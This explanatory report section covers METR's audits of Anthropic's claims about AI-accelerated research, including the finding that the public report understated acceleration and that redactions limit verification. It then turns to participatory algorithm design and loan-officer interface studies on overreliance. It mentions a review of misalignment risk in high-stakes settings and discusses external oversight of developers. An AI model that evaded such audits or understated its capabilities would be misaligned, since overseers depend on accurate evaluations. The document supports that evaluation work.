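### What METR found at Anthropic

METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The concern is that AI systems that speed up AI research could make new models powerful faster than anyone can make them safe. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. It published an updated review along with the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes Anthropic had discussed.

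Anthropic reported in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The consultant Markus Brinsa describes the difference between the versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

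The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have seemed more reassuring to a reader than the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found that the August report understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

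Only someone who had seen both versions could have found this. The lender has the same freedom when it chooses a baseline for a SHAP value, as Bordt and colleagues warned.

On the same day, METR published a broader study. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had received data on unreleased models, training metrics and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A composite of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

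Readers can't check how METR got from this wide range to its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the material could accelerate other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

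Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests the review may have had some influence, but does not prove it.

### What makes an audit worth trusting

With an audit, readers have to trust the auditor rather than the developer, so the terms of the audit matter as much as its verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published another METR review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under much weaker terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR had far more access in the November study,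 and Anthropic removed far more from the result. Counting redactions is a bad way to compare audits, because an auditor who sees little of value to a competitor can publish everything.

Evaluators' access is still growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace in its offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, commented that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The November study was weak on repeatability because METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

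Companies can reasonably keep some of this from the public to protect trade secrets. If the redacted pages explain how to do AI research faster, publishing them could worsen the problem that METR was investigating. Trade secrecy is a much less convincing reason to keep them from everyone. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect.

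Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. Pip White, who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

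Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He granted that there is a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from publication, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would address most of the worry about competitors, though it could leak. The committee would need help to understand it, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together.

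## What do user involvement and interface design add?

With an audit, refused applicants and loan officers depend on someone else's findings. The hypothetical lender could involve them more directly by letting them help design the loan model, or by redesigning the officers' software so that officers catch more bad recommendations.

### Consulted, included or able to refuse

Participation can give people very different amounts of power. The lender could consult freelancers about irregular income and then decide for itself. It could design the model with them, so that their choices go straight into the calculation. Or it could give them the power to change the model or stop the lender from using it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes current practice as so varied that it lacks shared principles.

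Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their jobs and workplaces, as Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) recount in *WeBuildAI*. Large American companies adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s while developing office technology, because they wanted better products at lower cost. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), the products improved, but the process was very unlikely to empower participants.

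People sometimes reject a system even when no one has asked for their opinion. Developers in Boston wrote software to set school start times, partly to reduce racial disparities. Residents objected because the software didn't account for other things they cared about, and the city never adopted it. Lee and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a definition of fairness has to suit the community it applies to.

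### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers drive it there. Staff used to choose each recipient themselves, and on a busy day one person might handle more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipients got 70% of the donations, partly because staff tended to think of places they had used recently. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly, but sending it to the neediest places could mean longer drives.

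Lee and colleagues spent a year designing an algorithm with 23 participants, who were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations. It works like this:

1. Each participant compares pairs of possible recipients that differ in distance, local poverty, size and other factors. Software learns from these choices how much weight the participant gives each factor. Participants can also write their own scoring rules and keep whichever model represents them better.
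2. For every new donation, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients.
3. A voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings.
4. A member of staff sees the top twelve recipients and chooses one.

The score of recipient *a* is

$$B(a) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(m - r_i(a)\bigr)$$

where *m* is the number of possible recipients, *r<sub>i</sub>(a)* is the position of *a* in participant *i*'s ranking, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that participant's share of the vote. Participants thought the groups should have unequal shares. On average they gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

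Suppose there are 100 votes and three pantries, and each vote gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second. The staff models have 46 votes and rank the pantries A, B, C. Everyone else's models have 54 votes and rank them B, C, A. Pantry A gets 46 × 2 = 92 points, B gets 46 × 1 + 54 × 2 = 154, and C gets 54. Pantry B wins, although the staff preferred A and have more votes than any other single group.

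Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the staff had made:

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations received by the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
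| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Compared with the staff's past choices, the algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. But choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement in equality may have come from no longer relying on staff members' memories. These figures also don't show how much the participants' views contributed, because there was no comparison with an algorithm that engineers had designed alone.

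### Finding faults or winning acceptance?

The project did uncover some faults in the charity's own practice. Staff discovered that they had been applying different rules, with some favouring mid-sized organisations and others larger ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers cared just as much about recipients' needs.

Participants said that including several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. One volunteer later came to trust the charity less, after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. This is a strength of the project, because it gave her information that could lower her trust as well as raise it.

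Involving people might help the lender most by producing a list of biases to test for. In the loan experiment where universities stood in for gender, a graduate of one of the women's colleges could have pointed out the proxy. A freelancer might explain that clients often pay December's invoices in February, so a model that uses only January's bank statement will underestimate her income.

People may also accept a system because they have a little control over it, whether or not they have improved it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well high-school students had done in a mathematics test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. They knew that the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles (places in a ranking from 1 to 100).

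In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The figure was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. An online experiment with 816 people then varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
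|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

A two-percentile adjustment can hardly improve the forecasts. Even if people always adjusted them in the right direction, the average error would still be at least 15.5 percentiles. Yet this small amount of control raised acceptance of the model by 21 percentage points.

Accepting the model was a good choice here because it forecast better than the participants did. In a third experiment, people who chose to rely on their own forecasts in the final round were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who could adjust them by no more than 10 percentiles were off by 17.9. But people would probably also welcome a little control over a bad model. If a lender let its officers move each risk score by two points, the officers might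 object less to a biased model, even though such small adjustments would correct almost none of the bias.

### The case against participation

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Sloane and colleagues, warns against "participation-washing", in which a show of involvement makes a system look more legitimate than it is. The paper divides existing participation into work, consultation and justice. It argues that companies should recognise helping with design as work, that consultation has to fit its setting, and that participation for justice must be genuine and long-term. Companies, however, tend to want methods they can apply anywhere and on a large scale.

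*Power to the People?* gives the example of companies that use people's social media data to develop AI without their knowledge. It argues that these people are not participating, even though they contribute data, because nobody can participate without knowing it.

The food project avoided some of these problems. Lee and colleagues offered participants $10 an hour, and the participants' models directly affected the rankings. But eight of the 23 took part only in the early sessions because their jobs or schedules changed, and all but one of the participants were white. The people who would eat the food had no part in the design, and employees of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. The researchers explain that these people knew little about how deliveries worked and that the charity did not have their contact details. A lender could similarly consult its existing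 customers, who are easy to reach, instead of the people it has refused.

Sloane and colleagues propose a shared database of failed participation projects, so that designers can learn from them. To judge a single project, outsiders could ask the lender which features of the model changed because a participant objected, and whether participants could have stopped its release. If nothing changed and participants could not have stopped the release, their involvement is poor evidence that the model deserves trust.

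### Designs for the loan officer's screen

Most people will never help to build a model, but its interface affects everyone who uses it. These are some of the ways a lender could change how people meet the model's recommendations:

| Design | At the lender | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | The officer records a decision before seeing the model's | The recommendation cannot shape her first opinion, and a disagreement prompts a second look |
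| Delayed advice | The recommendation appears after 30 seconds | She has time to think about the application |
| Stated uncertainty | The screen reads "62% confident" | She can concentrate on the likeliest mistakes |
| Linked sources | Clicking on the income figure opens the payslip | She can check a claim quickly |
| Conversation | She asks the system why it recommends a refusal | She can get an answer to her own question |
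| Appeal | The applicant asks a person to reconsider | Someone who knows the facts and has a lot at stake does the checking |

A design can reduce overreliance without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose officers accept 90% of the model's right recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time. Their decisions are correct 84% of the time. Now suppose two new screens each reduce overreliance, cutting acceptance of wrong recommendations from 70% to 50%. The first makes officers suspicious of everything, so they might also accept only 70% of right recommendations, and their accuracy would fall to 68%. The second helps them recognise mistakes, so they might still accept 90% of right recommendations, and their accuracy would rise to 86%.

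Experiments that make this distinction have had mixed results. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. The interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are weak evidence of how experienced loan officers would behave.

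### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied such interruptions, which they call cognitive forcing functions, to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people follow or ignore an AI based on a general impression of how good it is, and rarely study each explanation.

In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three other designs were meant to make people think. One made them decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them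 wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Some participants had no AI.

The designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance significantly compared with the two simpler designs, but did not eliminate it. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which they found harder to use and trusted less. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective designs.

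Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, as identified by a standard personality measure. Such a design might help a lender's most careful officers but do little for those who most need help.

A fall in overreliance alone does not settle whether people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Asking for people's own judgement first certainly doesn't guarantee that they will defend it. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. These figures come from the answers on which people started out disagreeing with the AI, with one of the two being right:

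- When the person was right and the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers (46%).
- When the person was wrong and the AI was right, people corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%).

People deferred to bad advice about as often as to good. Their accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure could help an officer decide which recommendations to check. Suppose the lender's model is 97% confident about 80% of applications and 62% confident about the rest, and these confidence figures are accurate. The model is then right 90% of the time, but 76% of its mistakes are in the less confident fifth of applications.

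With the times assumed earlier (20 minutes for a full assessment and an hour for each mistake), reassessing an uncertain application saves an officer almost 23 minutes on average, so she should do it. Reassessing a confident recommendation saves less than two minutes, so she would reasonably accept it.

Chen and colleagues tested six designs, each with a group of 18 people: written explanations, visual explanations, the AI's confidence level, a request for the user's own confidence, questions meant to prompt reflection, and a chart of past performance. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence level (p = 0.004). The abstract also reports improvement from written explanations and performance charts, but the results section instead reports it from visual explanations, and some labels seem to have been mixed up. Showing the AI's confidence level is the only design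 supported in both sections, and 18 people is a small group.

The evidence from the meal experiment is less favourable. Buçinca and colleagues grouped the version that showed a confidence figure with the simple designs, and people relied on wrong suggestions more with the simple designs than with the ones that forced them to think.

Confidence figures are also useful only if they are lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. A model that has learned to diagnose a disease from a hospital's tag may be completely confident and wrong. A model may also be overconfident about one group. If it is 97% confident in its decisions on some freelancers but right about only 80% of them, an officer who trusts the figure will skip the applications she most needs to check.

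### Conversation makes the AI more persuasive

Refused applicants, officers and engineers have different questions, so a system that can answer any of them could help. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with a task similar to the invented lender's. They asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

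One group saw the advice without an explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, a counterfactual and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Three groups got the same explanations through a chat. One chat was scripted, one was scripted but also referred to the reasons users had given for their own decision, and one used GPT-4, now an older language model, to answer questions that users phrased themselves.

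| | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the right answer when the AI was right | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

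All four ways of providing explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. The scripted chat significantly increased how often people switched to the right answer, but overreliance also increased by a large amount.

The language-model chat protected people least from bad advice. Its users gave up their own right answers 89% of the time. They also took almost three times as long as people without explanations, so spending more time with a system doesn't necessarily mean examining its advice more carefully. He and colleagues suggest that fluent answers gave people an illusion of understanding. The factors these users relied on matched the model's SHAP ranking less closely than those used by the other groups with explanations, even though the chat users could ask about that ranking.

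Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so individual scores are unreliable. The researchers also added the language-model group as a follow-up to their original plan. Still, overreliance increased in every group with explanations. Reminding people of their own reasons, which resembles the forcing designs, made no significant difference compared with the ordinary scripted chat.

### Counterfactuals that give a range

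A smaller change is to reword the explanation. A counterfactual explanation usually gives a single alternative, such as "with a floor area of 120 square metres, the AI would have predicted a price above £400,000". An interval-based counterfactual gives a range instead, such as "between 120 and 135 square metres", which describes more of the model's behaviour and gives the reader more options.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices using an AI's prediction with either no explanation, a score for each feature's importance, a single counterfactual or a range. People who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation. They also chose the AI's estimate over their own significantly more often when they later had to pick one. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid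 three of the house's ten features.

Ranges were the only type of explanation that did better than none, but the differences between the types were not significant, so the paper's claim that ranges are clearly superior to the others is too strong. People who saw ranges were also no better at predicting the AI's output for a new house, so there is little evidence that they understood the AI better.

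The experiment measured how much people relied on the AI, not whether they could recognise its bad estimates. Since the AI was generally more accurate than the participants, relying on it more was usually a good idea. The same increase in reliance could be harmful with a worse model.

### Linking claims to their sources

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a way to check a chatbot's statements about data. Suppose a shop asks a chatbot how people use its website, and the chatbot answers that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their shopping carts. The user can hover over the number to see that the chatbot selected visits from mobile phones in South Africa, found that 67.3% of users put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. Most chatbots offer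 only the program code for such a calculation, and many users cannot read code.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants saw ten statements with these citations, with code or with no explanation, and rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In the first experiment every statement was correct, and people who saw citations or code gave higher ratings than those who saw neither. That result alone could mean just that explanations are persuasive. The second experiment included four wrong statements:

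| Shown with the statement | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

People who saw citations rated correct statements higher, and wrong ones much lower, than people who saw no explanation. A good interface should produce this pattern, and few other designs have come close. People who saw citations also rated the chatbot less reliable overall than people who saw code did (0.77 compared with 1.80), which was reasonable because they had noticed more of its mistakes.

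However, the wrong statements were already marked in red, and the panel beside them highlighted the conflicting number. The experiment therefore tested whether people would believe an accurate warning, not whether they could find an error the software had missed. The comparison with code is still informative, because people who saw code got no warning yet rated wrong statements much lower than correct ones. A fair test of citations would remove the red marks or put some on correct statements.

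Law and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings also don't show whether people would have made better decisions, and the lead author works for a company, Adaptive Machines. But the result fits earlier evidence that people catch more errors when checking is easy. A loan officer could use the same design to open the payslip behind an income figure. It would help her check facts against documents, but not make judgements such as whether the applicant's debts are too high.

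### A way to appeal

An appeal lets the applicant, rather than the officer, check the decision. She may know that the lender's facts are wrong and be able to prove it. For this to work, the lender has to state in the refusal which facts it used, let her correct them, and send the case to someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Ideally, that reviewer should decide before seeing the model's score, for the same reason that an officer should.

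Appeals will correct few mistakes if few people use them. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 500 people a year. If 10% of them appeal and reviewers reverse 60% of those refusals, 30 people get their loans and 470 do not. The most vulnerable applicants may be the least likely to appeal, because they lack time, confidence or fluent English. Appeals also need to be quick, because a dispute that lasts years, like the Austrian customer's, does not help someone who needs a loan this month.

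Appeal outcomes can also help the lender find faults. If reviewers reverse 40% of the refusals that freelancers appeal but only 10% of those that other applicants appeal, engineers have a good reason to test how the model treats freelancers. People who appeal are not typical of everyone who was refused, so these figures are grounds for suspecting bias rather than a measure of it. They also leave out people the model wrongly approved, who have no reason to complain.

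An appeal route could also make people more willing to accept refusals even if it corrects none of them. The participants Dietvorst and colleagues studied valued even a nearly useless amount of control, and applicants may likewise feel better about a system that lets them object. The lender should therefore publish how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often an appeal changes the decision.

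### Patterns too large for one screen

All of these designs help someone to question a particular output, but unequal treatment may be visible only across many of them. Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one racial group and 56% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each refusal may have a reasonable explanation, accurate figures and a link to the right payslip. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap by counting approvals, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, someone would need this many applications from each group:

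$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

Here *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the two approval rates. An officer who handled 20 applications a day, ten from each group, would need about 240 working days to see enough applications. She would also have to know each applicant's race, record every decision and check that the groups were equally qualified. A refused applicant could not discover the gap, because she would know only the decision on her own application.

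The lender could add approval rates for each group to the officer's screen, but someone would first have to collect and analyse the decisions, and the officer could not correct the pattern by changing a single decision. User involvement could do more here than interface design. Refused applicants could help choose which groups the lender compares and how large a gap it should tolerate. Engineers have no special authority to decide either question. If the lender only consults the applicants, though, it can still decide not to run the comparison.
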